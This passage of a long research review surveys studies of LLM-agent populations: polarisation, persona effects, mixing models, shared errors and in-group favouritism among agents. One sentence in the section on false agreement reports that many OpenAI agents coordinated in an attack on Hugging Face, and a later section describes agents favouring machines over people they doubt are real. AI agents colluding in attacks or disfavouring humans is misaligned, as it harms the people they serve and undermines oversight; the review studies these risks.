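Yang found that these models do not polarise unless a prompt makes them, but three of the five frontier models still maintained a wide disagreement without any backfire. The agents met for only four rounds and might have moved closer in a longer meeting, although a group pull near zero suggests they would have done so slowly. Yang didn't measure distrust or set the agents to compete for anything, so the meetings are evidence of lasting disagreement but not of distrust or conflict. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the downloadable models, had a group pull of −0.10, which would mean that it moved slightly away from the group, but Yang tested only the five frontier models for backfire.

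### Why one model learned the opposite

These results seem to contradict Caticha and colleagues, who found that a language model could take a speaker's answer as evidence for the opposite answer. But the model in their tests knew the speaker's past record, while Yang's hostile neighbour had an opposing opinion and no record of being wrong.

A likely explanation is that language models reverse a message when they have reason to think the speaker is usually mistaken, and that hostility alone isn't such a reason. This is an inference, because neither study varied both the speaker's record and hostility, and the two studies used different models.

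If the inference is right, tests between agents with no shared history will understate the risk for agents that remember each other, because an agent that keeps notes on its neighbours' mistakes would build up the kind of record that leads to reversal.

### Agreement that comes from the model

Convergence can also be misleading, because agents may be moving towards their model's prior rather than averaging each other's opinions. In 2023, Chuang and colleagues reported that networks of language-model agents tended towards consensus, and attributed this to an inherent bias towards accurate information. Yang re-examined the claim by starting groups from different average opinions. Groups that start higher should end higher if the agents are averaging, but all groups should end in the same place if the model's prior determines the result.

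Let m be the group's average at the start, p the answer the model gives when asked alone, and κ the weight of that answer in the result:

- final average = (1 − κ) × m + κ × p

When Claude agents discussed the claim that the Earth is flat, κ was about 1. The groups started from an average of about 48, and Claude's own answer was about 2, so the formula predicts a fall of 46 points. The measured fall was 46.2. On debatable questions, such as remote work and nuclear power, groups on all four models that Yang tested stayed within about 1.5 points of their starting average. Chuang and colleagues' explanation therefore combines two processes. Agents average their views on open questions, but on some settled questions they return to the model's own answer.

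The models also differ in how strongly their existing knowledge shapes their answers. On the flat Earth question, GPT-5.5 groups fell by 46 points, DeepSeek groups by 18 and Gemini groups by less than 1. To check that the ends of the scale weren't distorting the results, Yang asked how much of the Earth's surface is water (about 71%). Qwen groups reached that figure whether they started at 15% or 90%, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed close to where they started.

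Shared training can thus lead agents to agree without persuading each other. But it does so mainly on settled facts, and lasting disputes are more likely over questions their training leaves open.

### A population that split into two camps

Other researchers have reported populations of agents that divide much as people do. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024), an early example, found that agents moved towards extreme positions in echo chambers, where they mostly met views like their own.

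Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) later ran a much larger simulation, described in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, with 1,000 agents running on GPT-3.5. Each agent had an opinion on a five-step scale from left to right, but no biography. In every round, an agent wrote down reasons for its opinion, chose whether to contact someone it knew or a stranger, and tried to persuade them. It could also cut off contact.

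At the start, 40% of the agents were neutral. By the end, the neutral share had fallen to 22.5% on party loyalty, 5.1% on banning abortion and 0.4% on gun control. The other agents had formed a left-leaning camp and a right-leaning camp. Agents described members of their own camp more warmly than members of the other camp, which resembles affective polarisation in people.

The division depended on agents choosing their own contacts. Exchanges within a camp rose sharply, to between 48.5% and 88.3% of the total. When Piao and colleagues replaced the self-chosen network with a random or fixed one, a single camp dominated. Yang's networks were fixed, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Agents outside the laboratory also seem to seek out similar agents. Hashemi and Macy found this tendency in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, which used a year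 of data, including 7 million posts, from 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network run on language models.

The two studies disagree about backfire. Piao and colleagues found that contact with opponents did not reliably moderate an agent and could leave it more extreme. But each agent updated on messages from all its contacts together, so like-minded contacts may have caused some of the movement. Yang changed only one neighbour's opinion, which is a cleaner test. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, although Piao and colleagues report similar overall results with GPT-4o and Llama-3.

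Piao and colleagues measured polarisation as the average distance from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 2. A population in which everyone holds the same extreme view would score 2, while one split evenly between moderate left and moderate right would score only 1. They tested remedies on a population that had already divided. Telling agents to be open-minded lowered the score by 11.8%, and messages from neutral influencers lowered it by 8.8%, more than changing the network did. The agents therefore became more moderate on average, but the score doesn't measure how far the two camps moved towards each other.

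### Six attempts to repair a simulated platform

A different platform design might reduce a division that depends on who meets whom. Larooij and Törnberg tested this in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025) on a simple simulated social network with 500 agents, mostly run on GPT-4o-mini. Agents could post, repost and follow one another. Half of each agent's timeline came from accounts it followed, and half came from popular posts by strangers.

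The agents mostly followed others from their own party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the *E–I index*, which is the number of links between groups minus the number within groups, divided by the total. It runs from −1, when no links cross between groups, to 1, when all of them do. The average over five runs was −0.84, which means about 8% of follows crossed party lines. The most-followed tenth of users received 75–80% of all follows. More partisan users tended to gain slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

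Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes to the platform, in stronger forms than a commercial company would be likely to accept:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts by date instead of popularity | Attention became much more equal, but party sorting did not fall and partisan users gained more influence |
| Show strangers' less reposted posts first | Attention became somewhat more equal, with no effect on party sorting |
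| Show more posts from the other party | Little effect on any measure |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Party sorting fell slightly (an index of −0.74) and partisan users lost influence, but attention became more unequal |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Agents followed and reposted more, with little change in party sorting |
| Hide users' biographies | Little effect |

At best, the share of follows across party lines rose only from about 8% to about 13%. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problem may lie in the basic structure of such platforms. Agents react to partisan posts by reposting them, reposts determine whom others discover, and the resulting follows determine what everyone sees next.

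This would be a self-reinforcing division in who follows whom, but the study didn't measure whether opinions also moved apart. Researchers also hope to use simulations like this one to choose which platform changes are worth testing on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) takes this approach because trials with real users are slow and expensive. For the simulations to be useful in this way, the sorting has to come from the platform and not from the way researchers describe the agents.

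### Does the division come from the personas?

Larooij and Törnberg gave each agent on their platform a persona built from one person's answers to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. In the prompt, they told the agent that it loved any politician or group the person had rated 90 or more out of 100 and hated any rated 10 or less. An agent might therefore be told that it loves Joe Biden and journalists and hates Donald Trump.

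In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) tested how much these statements matter. They kept the platform the same and removed three parts of the persona in turn: the loves and hates, the party identity and the past vote. The agents kept their general ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues they considered important.

When the agents had full personas, almost none of their follows crossed party lines, even though the feed favoured posts from the other party. As Michailidis and colleagues removed the persona statements, the share of follows that crossed party lines rose towards the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among US legislators on Twitter. Removing the statements about what the agents loved and hated together with their party identity made the largest difference.

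They also removed the same statements from only the public biographies that other agents could see. This hardly changed the network, so the agents seem to have been following their own instructions rather than mainly reacting to the labels of the agents they met.

A questionnaire given before the simulation began, when the agents had not yet interacted with anyone, supports the same conclusion. Agents with full personas reported a gap between their feelings for their own party and for the other that was 15 points wider than the gap among the survey respondents they represented. Every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats.

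Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the cause is *salience*, or how much a fact about a person matters to them. A survey records what someone thinks about a party but not how often they think about it. Once the answer is in a prompt, a model treats it as an instruction that applies all the time. To explore this, they told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. Political sorting did not fall, but as the political statements disappeared, agents began to sort by soccer instead, though never as strongly as they had by politics.

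The reduced personas are not necessarily the realistic ones. Democratic agents followed Republicans at a rate close to the Twitter figure only after all three cuts, and by then their stated feelings about the parties were milder than the survey respondents'. No version of the persona matched every real-world figure. The Twitter figures are also imperfect standards, because they come from legislators and from people who follow politicians. Still, the experiment shows that a few sentences in the persona can determine whether this simulation divides, so the platform alone doesn't explain the result.

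### What personality changes, and on which models

Personas can affect division even when they don't mention politics. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations, usually with 100 agents, using prompts that described the agents' personality traits. The agents discussed topics such as gun control and immigration, and the software regularly polled each one in private.

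On the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, making all the agents more agreeable brought their opinions together. In one run, 98% of them ended on the same side of the gun control question. Making them more neurotic produced two camps of nearly equal size, which lasted for all 30 rounds. The agreeable agents' opinions were, on average, more extreme than those in an ordinary population. Only 25 of their 598 replies went to an agent on the other side, compared with 72 of 435 in the ordinary population, even though pairs of agents with opposing opinions were only about a sixth less common.

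Variety among the agents had an even larger effect. Populations with mixed personalities held a wider range of opinions, but they talked across their differences more often and formed fewer separate groups. Populations of similar agents agreed more but were more closed. Spread of opinion therefore differs from separation into groups, and a study that measures only one can misrepresent how divided a population is.

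Bin Tareaf checked whether the software had produced these results. The feed favoured posts from agents with similar opinions, which might have created the separation, but removing that preference changed almost nothing. The private questions had also reminded agents of their previous answer and the average opinion they had seen. Removing those reminders changed some of the smaller effects but not the main ones.

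But most of the effects of single traits did not carry over to other models. High neuroticism increased the variance of opinions by 0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.07 on Qwen2.5-14B, but reduced it by 1.78 on Qwen2.5-7B. Across ten personality conditions and two other models, the direction of the effect on variance matched the main model in 10 of 20 comparisons, as expected by chance. All the models were small, so the results may not apply to frontier systems. Still, they are a reason not to conclude from one model that a certain kind of persona makes agents divide.

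Bin Tareaf also tested whether discussion improved the agents' factual knowledge. Agents changed their minds about contested policies but barely revised their private estimates of real-world quantities. In another task, agents had to choose between two candidates. The facts that everyone knew favoured the worse candidate, while the facts that favoured the better one were scattered among individuals. After discussion, only about 12% of agents on the main model chose correctly. Discussion did not ensure that agents shared the evidence they needed to choose correctly.

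### Playing a partisan and speaking for oneself

A model that plays a loyal Democrat is predicting what such a person would write. Its output shows how the model depicts partisans, which may be a caricature. To learn whether AI systems would divide on their own, researchers would instead need to ask agents questions without assigning them characters, and check whether their answers move apart as they interact.

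None of these simulations does this fully, since even Yang's default agents began with an opinion the researcher had chosen. But some show what happens when a model's own tendencies conflict with its role. Claude and GPT agents gave up an assigned belief in a flat Earth. In Piao and colleagues' first runs, right-leaning agents sometimes moved left after talking to another right-leaning agent, but left-leaning agents did not move right. Piao and colleagues attribute this to a left-leaning bias in the model and to agents whose statements didn't match their assigned opinions. One supposedly neutral agent said it strongly supported the Democrats.

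Piao and colleagues responded by making agents check their messages and opinions for consistency and rewrite them where necessary. The left and right camps then became balanced, which they take as evidence that the division comes from interaction. Two camps had formed before the check was added, though the left one was larger. But the check also held agents to their assigned positions and suppressed a tendency that would have drawn them towards one side, so the even split depended partly on the check.

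In all of these cases, the model's tendencies pulled its agents towards a common position. This suggests that copies of one model, speaking for themselves, are less likely to form opposing camps than the partisan simulations imply. The inference is weakest for questions on which the model has no strong view, and agents that share a model don't always converge, as the wide disagreements in Yang's text meetings show.

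The distinction matters less once agents act. An agent instructed to distrust a rival supplier can cancel that supplier's orders whether or not the underlying model has that opinion. Companies and political groups may have reasons to write such instructions, and the soccer experiment suggests that agents can also sort themselves into groups over subjects that aren't political. Someone who controls the prompts can easily remove this kind of division, since deleting a few sentences was enough on the simulated platform. It is harder when the prompts belong to rival owners who each want their own agent to stay loyal.

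## Does mixing different AI models make disagreement last?

In most of those simulations, every persona ran on the same model. Agents from rival developers may be less likely to converge. If differences in how agents form beliefs can prolong a dispute, agents on different models should disagree more at the start than personas on one model do, and some of that extra disagreement should remain after discussion.

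### Different models start further apart

*Artificial consensus* occurs when agents choose the same option regardless of the values assigned in their prompts. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) tested whether using several models would reduce it, running 60 panels on each of two policy questions, one about child welfare and one about housing. Each panel had seven evaluators with assigned values, such as safety, practicality or simplicity. The evaluators read a three-round debate in which three other agents had each argued for one policy, then ranked the three policies without seeing one another's rankings. For each question, Mistral-7B filled every role in 25 panels, while seven different models of similar size filled the seven evaluator roles in the other 35.

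Sela measured how concentrated the first choices were, on a scale where 0% is an even split and 100% is unanimity. The last column converts the result into evaluators:

| Question | Models in the panel | Concentration of first choices | Average backing for the leading policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | One | 70.9% | 5.6 of 7 |
| Child welfare | Seven | 46.1% | 4.5 of 7 |
| Housing | One | 46.0% | 4.5 of 7 |
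| Housing | Seven | 22.9% | 3.4 of 7 |

On housing, public housing won in 23 of 25 runs with single-model panels. With mixed panels, rent control won in 15 of 35 runs, public housing in 12 and deregulation in 3, and the rest were ties. On child welfare, where one policy offered families more help than the others, mixing models led to more dissenters but rarely changed which policy won.

Three of the seven evaluators had the same assigned value, safety, but ran on different models. On child welfare, Gemma2-9B consistently backed established methods, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often drifted into arguing about performance. The model therefore made a difference beyond the assigned value, though part of that difference was poor role-playing. Sela had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate from 0 to 1 how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned value. Gemma averaged about 0.97 and Qwen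 about 0.59. Across both questions, evaluators reasoned faithfully on both sides for only about half of the pairs of values that should have clashed. The baseline also used only one model, Mistral-7B, and another model might have agreed with itself less often.

In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of model and persona more cleanly. They placed 48 agents on a network and gave them 20 claims about medicines, half of them true, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma." Some populations ran entirely on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model. Others also included 14 models of the same family and size, fine-tuned for fields such as medicine, chemistry and mathematics. Each agent first judged a claim alone. In each of the next ten rounds, it saw how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, along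 with their job titles.

Agreement here is the share of agents that gave the most common answer, whether or not it was right:

| Population | Agreement before contact | Agreement after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one role | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| One model, random job titles | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Fifteen models, random job titles | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Fifteen models, job titles matching their training | 0.72 | 0.86 |

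Giving the agents different job titles lowered their initial agreement by 7 points, and giving them different models lowered it by another 23. Matching an agent's title to its training made no detectable difference. Distinct titles made agents change their beliefs more, but the agents often changed them back.

### What happens when the models hear each other

The mixed populations moved further towards agreement than the others but still ended with less of it. Mixing models could therefore appear to promote consensus if only the change were reported, or to prevent it if only the final level were. The mixed populations changed more partly because they started with more disagreement, and agents that all start with the same answer can't come any closer. In a typical mixed population of 48 agents, about 14 were outside the largest group at the start and about 6 after ten rounds. Where only the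 job titles differed, one or two remained outside.

Ten rounds are too few to tell whether those six would have held out. The agents also saw only the previous round's answers and had no record of earlier ones, so they couldn't learn to distrust a neighbour. Savcisens and colleagues did find that some agents in the mixed populations were consistently more influential than others. With random job titles, differences between agents accounted for 5.75% of the variation in how far neighbours followed them, compared with 0.81% when all the agents ran on one model. The difference is real but small, and it does not amount to a fixed set of leaders and followers.

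Influence looked far more unequal in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Five models discussed an invented topic, "What kind of person is Noah?", for 20 rounds. The prompts gave DeepSeek V3 a strongly positive opinion, GPT-4o mini a positive one, Qwen2.5 a neutral one, Mistral Large a negative one and Llama 3.3 a strongly negative one. A separate program scored how positive each message was, and He and colleagues used these scores to estimate how much weight each model gave to each of the others.

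DeepSeek appeared to give 76% of the weight to Qwen's previous opinion, 24% to Mistral's and none to its own. In a second version, where the agents could also see their own first message, Llama gave 69% of the weight to its own latest opinion and most of the rest to DeepSeek's. He and colleagues conclude that the mixed group reached consensus more slowly than groups of five agents all running on the same model.

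In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, lasting disagreement depends on agents returning to their first opinions. In He and colleagues' estimates, only Mistral did this to any real extent, giving its first opinion about 14% of the weight. Their equations therefore imply that the other four models would eventually settle close to Mistral's first opinion. Llama would take longer than the others but would still get there.

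These estimates are fragile, however. GPT-4o mini gave DeepSeek 29% of the weight in one version and none in the other. He and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one arrangement of opinions, so nobody can tell whether Llama resisted because of its training or because it was given an extreme position. Swapping the opinions among the models would help separate the two.

Sela's evaluators never saw each other's rankings, so the main experiment measures how much they differed before any contact. Three earlier versions of the system suggest that those differences were fragile. In the first, Sela showed the evaluators everyone else's criticisms, and they switched to whichever policy nobody had criticised, usually one that none of them had chosen at first. In the second, a single relevant counter-argument was enough to change their positions. In the third, they reread only their own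 reasoning, and none changed its vote in ten trials. Sela concludes that models of this size either keep a position or give it up completely. Larger models may respond differently, since the frontier models that Yang tested shifted gradually when they saw a neighbour's opinion.

### How strong a difference has to be

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, offers a way to work out when a mixed group will stay divided. The mathematics comes from the physics of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. Suppose agents must choose between two symbols, O and I, and neither is correct. In each round, they see what the others chose and choose again. Let m be the group's average choice, which is 1 if everyone chooses O and −1 if everyone chooses I. For agents on a single model:

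- new m = tanh(c × m + h)

Here h is the model's own leaning towards O, and c is the strength of its pull towards the majority. This pull grows with the number of other agents the model can see. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's replies more random, weakens both the leaning and the pull. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1.

If c is above 1, a slight leaning can spread through the whole group. For example, when h is 0.1, an agent on its own would choose O about 55% of the time. With the same h and c at 2, the average rises over five rounds (0.10, 0.29, 0.59, 0.86, 0.95), and by the fifth about 97% of the agents choose O.

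In a mixed group, each model responds to the majority according to its own c and h, and the new m is the average of these responses. Suppose half of the agents lean towards O and half lean equally towards I, with c still at 2. What happens depends on how strongly they lean:

- If each half leans by 0.1, an even split is unstable. Any chance majority grows until about 98% of the agents choose the same symbol.
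- If each half leans by 1, the group stays divided, and about 88% of each half choose the symbol they prefer.

Mixing models therefore preserves disagreement only if the models' own preferences are strong compared with their tendency to conform. Two models with slightly different training could agree almost as much as two copies of the same model.

Okawa tested the theory with groups of three agents on GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, while artificially pushing them by varying amounts towards one symbol or the other. The final average ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the single-model groups and from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. These are averages over 20 runs, so a value near zero could mean that the three agents were split, or that they agreed on O in some runs and on I in others. The result is therefore stronger evidence that mixing models weakens a shared bias than that it makes disagreement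 last. Okawa also studied more realistic tasks, including investment advice, but the agents in those mixed groups differed in sampling temperature, not in model.

### Do mixed pairs argue about different things?

Two agents on the same model can misunderstand each other too. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had 32 models solve mazes in pairs. Each agent could see about half of the squares, and the two had to agree on every move. In one pair, both agents ran on Grok-3, so their training was identical. They disagreed because one gave positions as row and then column, while the other used column and then row, so the same two numbers meant different squares to each of them.

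Davidson and colleagues searched a sample of the conversations for disputes. Some were about facts, such as whether a square was a wall, and others were about strategy or what a description meant. After adjusting for how capable the models were, the odds of a dispute were 40% lower between copies of the same model than between different models. For example, if half of the conversations between different models contained a dispute, about 38% of those between copies would. The subject of a dispute hardly depended on whether the models matched. The odds that it was about strategy or meaning rather than facts were only 3% lower between copies.

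So mixing models made disputes more common but did not produce a new kind. Strong models argued about strategy and meaning significantly more often than moderately capable ones, perhaps because their plans were more elaborate.

The partners could often repair a misunderstanding. Gemini 2.5 Flash once objected to a correct move, then withdrew its objection after Grok-3-mini went back over what each of them could see. Agents also copied each other's conventions. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 on average if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did, where 1 means that they reached the goal. When GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, o3 partly adopted its looser way of describing the maze. Imitation can therefore remove a difference between models by replacing the better method with the worse one.

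These agents had strong reason to resolve their disagreements, because neither could reach the goal without the other. Agents competing for shares of a budget would have less reason to revisit a disputed point, and some reason to keep it unclear.

### Checkable answers and questions of value

Mixing models seems to matter more for questions of value than for questions of fact. Sela reports that Fang and colleagues found that mixed groups converged as much as single-model groups when the task had a correct answer. Sela's explanation is that evidence leads different models to the same answer, whereas on questions of value a group converges because its members share leanings from their training. Using several models disrupts only the agreement that comes from shared training.

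The medical claims don't fit this account well. Each had a known answer, yet the fifteen models still ended with less agreement than one model did. But the agents had only their own training and a count of their neighbours' opinions, so they couldn't check the claims during the discussion. In the maze, an agent could point to its own half of the map. The useful distinction may therefore be whether the agents can carry out a test they both accept, not simply whether a correct answer exists. Two medical agents with access to the same drug register would probably settle most of these claims quickly.

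Checking a register can't settle how much weight a child welfare service should give to keeping families together. On such questions of value, models with strong and opposed leanings could disagree indefinitely. A group of agents running on the same model is also most misleading on these questions, because the agents amplify a slight leaning in one another and nothing outside the group corrects it.

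### Different models make the same mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same text, so models from different companies often make the same errors, which also makes lasting disagreement less likely. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have matched only a third of the time. Models with the same developer or the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

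Later work found similar patterns on questions that have no wrong answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. These models and the ones Kim and colleagues studied are older than today's frontier models, so the exact figures may have changed.

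The claims that Savcisens and colleagues used show what shared error can look like. One false claim was that atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, is a treatment for aggression. In a preliminary test, the medical model was certain that the claim was false, and none of the other 14 models gave the right answer. Only three of the 48 agents in a mixed population ran on the medical model, so the truth would probably have started with a small minority under pressure to conform. Specialist training was no guarantee either. The medical model wrongly rejected the true claim that terbutaline treats asthma, as did most of the others. (Savcisens and colleagues picked claims on which the medical model and the rest gave varied results, so these two are not typical.)

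### Why false agreement is a rival risk

Agreement among several advisers is stronger evidence that their advice is right when they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three agents each wrongly call 10% of dangerous drugs safe. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about only 2.8% of those drugs. If they always make the same errors, the majority will be wrong about 10%, no better than a single agent, and every wrong verdict will be unanimous.

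Conflict between agents is at least noticeable, because orders are issued and then cancelled, and someone eventually asks why. When agents share a mistake, their agreement gives nobody a reason to investigate, and a doctor who rightly objects faces what look like three independent experts. Agents that think alike may also find it easier to act together against people's wishes, although acting together does not prove that they think alike. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that many agents of one developer, OpenAI, coordinated in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

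Reducing conflict and catching shared errors call for partly opposite remedies. Making agents more alike, or more willing to follow a majority, should reduce conflict between them, but it also makes a shared error harder to notice. Mixing models exposes more errors but leaves more disagreements for someone to settle. Its protection against shared errors depends on which models an operator chooses. An operator who picks the most accurate model from each of several companies may get less variety than expected, if the best models tend to be wrong about the same things.

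Weighting agents by the quality of their reasoning can also remove some of the variety. Sela gave more influence to evaluators whose arguments reflected their assigned values. On child welfare, the concentration of first choices fell from 46.1% to 40.8%, because several of the weaker reasoners had sided with the majority. But on housing it rose from 22.9% to 26.6%, because the two most faithful reasoners usually both backed deregulation. That rise could be chance, but Sela suggests publishing the weighted and unweighted results side by side so that readers can see which disagreements the weighting has hidden.

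## Do AI agents favour their own group over others and over humans?

Agents in a population that mixes models could also take sides according to model. Software often shows an agent which model its partner runs on, and the agent could treat partners with the same model name better. Psychologists call this *in-group bias*, and it could divide even agents that hold the same opinions. In simulations by Caticha and colleagues, agents split into two camps along a meaningless label once enough of them favoured their own label, but the researchers had built that bias in. Experiments on language models test whether the models already have it.

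These experiments concern three possible preferences: for agents with the same label, for agents with the same beliefs, and for machines over people. An agent could have one of these preferences without the others.

### Dividing points between strangers

In 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel reported that people favour their own group even when it was formed on a trivial basis. In the *minimal-group experiment*, a researcher sorts people into two groups by, for example, which paintings they like, and asks each person to divide rewards between two others. The allocator keeps nothing and knows only which group each recipient belongs to. People still tend to give more to the recipient from their own group. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) puts the typical gap at about 35% of the total, so that recipient would get roughly two-thirds of the rewards.

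In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on 64 agents, all using GPT-4o mini. A prompt told each agent that it was a middle-school student in Group A or Group B. The agent then chose one of 13 columns in a table of payoffs for two recipients. Column 1 was best for one recipient, column 13 was best for the other, and column 7 gave them equal payoffs. The experiment used three tables, which differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained.

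When both recipients came from the same group, the average choice stayed near the middle, between columns 6.5 and 6.9. When the recipients came from different groups, the agents favoured the insider:

| Outsider's loss per point gained by the insider | Payoffs in column 7 (insider, outsider) | Average column chosen | Payoffs in the nearest column | Average column when the outsiders were "human" |
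|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0, 0 | 4.67 | 4, −5 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 12, 12 | 4.17 | 15, 9 | 6.72 |
| Half a point | −2, −2 | 2.84 | 11, −10 | 6.95 |

In two of the tables, the agents typically took points away from outsiders, which goes beyond generosity to insiders. But their bias was weakest where it would have hurt the outsider most, and agents that mainly wanted to harm the other group would have been most biased there. The prompt also mentioned that each student's own total would depend on how others allocated points, so the agents may have favoured insiders hoping that insiders would do the same for them.

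The bias grew over repeated trials. Wang and colleagues suggest it reinforced itself because the agents wrote reflections into memory and drew on them later.

### Believing that the others are human

Wang and colleagues put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group was all human. The bias vanished in all three tables. It returned when the researchers led agents to doubt that the humans were real. Average choices then ranged from column 2.2 to column 6.5, depending on the table and on how the researchers created the doubt. They infer that the model has learned to treat people fairly, but only while it believes a person is present. They did not test agents that were unsure whether they were dealing with humans, as a deployed agent might be with an unknown customer.

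This is weak evidence that agents side with AI systems against people. The prompts cast the agents as schoolchildren, and in the first setting the outsiders were students too, so the bias was between two groups of imaginary children. But the experiment shows that an agent's belief about who it is dealing with can determine whether it shows a bias. Since agents often can't check whether a message comes from a person, people can't rely on being recognised as human to protect them.

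### Who gets the compliments

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) had 20 agents interact over 500 turns. Half were labelled Kappa and half Tilon. In each turn, one agent met a random partner and chose to compliment it, cooperate with it, offer an alliance, stay neutral, criticise it or gossip about someone else. An allocation task, by contrast, forces an agent to choose between two recipients. Software turned the agents' actions into trust scores between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5.

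Lee tested six small open models, and all six treated their own group better when group labels were visible. None showed any bias when the labels were hidden. Qwen3-8B, the most biased, stayed neutral towards outsiders 30 percentage points more often than towards insiders. In two consecutive turns, an agent using this model met an outsider and an insider whom it trusted equally, but it greeted the outsider neutrally and complimented the insider.

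No model criticised or gossiped more once it could see the labels. The bias lies in who receives each action, so an auditor who only counted actions of each type would miss it.

By the end, agents trusted insiders more than outsiders by between 0.014 and 0.100, depending on the model, and the gap was still growing. Much of the gap's size comes from Lee's scoring rules, under which a compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15 and a neutral greeting changed nothing. In a separate simulation without language models, each percentage point of favouritism in compliments added about 0.012 to the trust gap. A network with other rules could produce a much smaller or larger gap from the same behaviour. Agents did not distrust outsiders. On Falcon, another of the six models, average trust in outsiders rose to 0.62, compared with 0.67 for insiders. Limiting how often agents could cooperate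 did not widen the gap on any model.

Lee's second 2026 paper, *Toward a social psychology of AI*, is closer to Tajfel's design. According to *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), Lee sorted agents into arbitrary groups and found that they favoured their own in a single allocation, in which the allocator gave up nothing.

### When favouritism has a price

Chen argues that tasks in which agents give up nothing themselves exaggerate the effect of a group label. Chen ran societies of agents, usually eight in two groups, on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. In one version, an agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group. In the second, it could also keep points for itself. With GPT-4.1 mini, a visible label widened the gap between the two recipients by 6.2 points in the first version but only 1.8 in the second. Every OpenAI model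 with a large label effect showed a similar fall. Part of the fall is arithmetic, since an agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide unevenly. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the two recipients almost equal shares in both versions.

The behaviour that agents had seen mattered more than the label. After ten rounds of sharing points, favouritism under the costly version grew by a further 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. It also extended to strangers with the same label. To find out why, Chen replaced the ten real rounds with invented records and measured how many more points the insider then received:

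| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had shared equally | The agent's group had favoured the other | Groups had favoured themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
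| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Favouritism nearly disappeared after a history of equal treatment, and all 18 models favoured the outsider when their own group had done so. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. Agents loyal to their group would have favoured insiders whatever the record showed. Most models also gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group, though the four smallest OpenAI models did not.

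Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 decisions after real rounds, but it strongly favoured insiders after reading an invented history of favouritism. A model that looks fair in a new population may therefore behave differently in one that is already divided. Opus 5.5 was the exception. It copied generosity towards the other group but hardly copied favouritism towards its own. Some of these effects depend on the prompt's wording. Rewriting it in plain prose removed the effect of real history on GPT-4.1 mini. Chen makes the strong version of the claim only for nine models.

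Agents can keep a division going by conforming, even if they have no loyalty to their group. If agents copy the favouritism they see, newcomers who read the record could copy it too, even after the original agents have gone. But copying could also sustain equal treatment, as it did among the Astra agents, which began by sharing equally and then saw everyone else do the same.

### Partners who share one's beliefs

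In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) repeated a 1966 experiment by Rokeach and Mezei to study shared belief. In the original, a participant discussed a topic with two Black and two White people. One person of each race agreed with the participant and the other disagreed. The participant then chose two of the four to have coffee with or, in another version, to work with. There are six possible pairs, so about 17% of random choices would be the two people who agreed with the participant.

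White students picked that pair for coffee between 20% and 40% of the time, and job applicants picked it as coworkers about 60% of the time. Averaged over both versions, GPT-3.5 picked it 93% of the time, Qwen-2.5 67% and Llama-3 66%. The models therefore preferred like-minded partners more than people did, though Qwen and Llama were not far above the human figure for coworkers. The preference stayed strong when Borah and colleagues replaced race with meaningless groups such as A and B.

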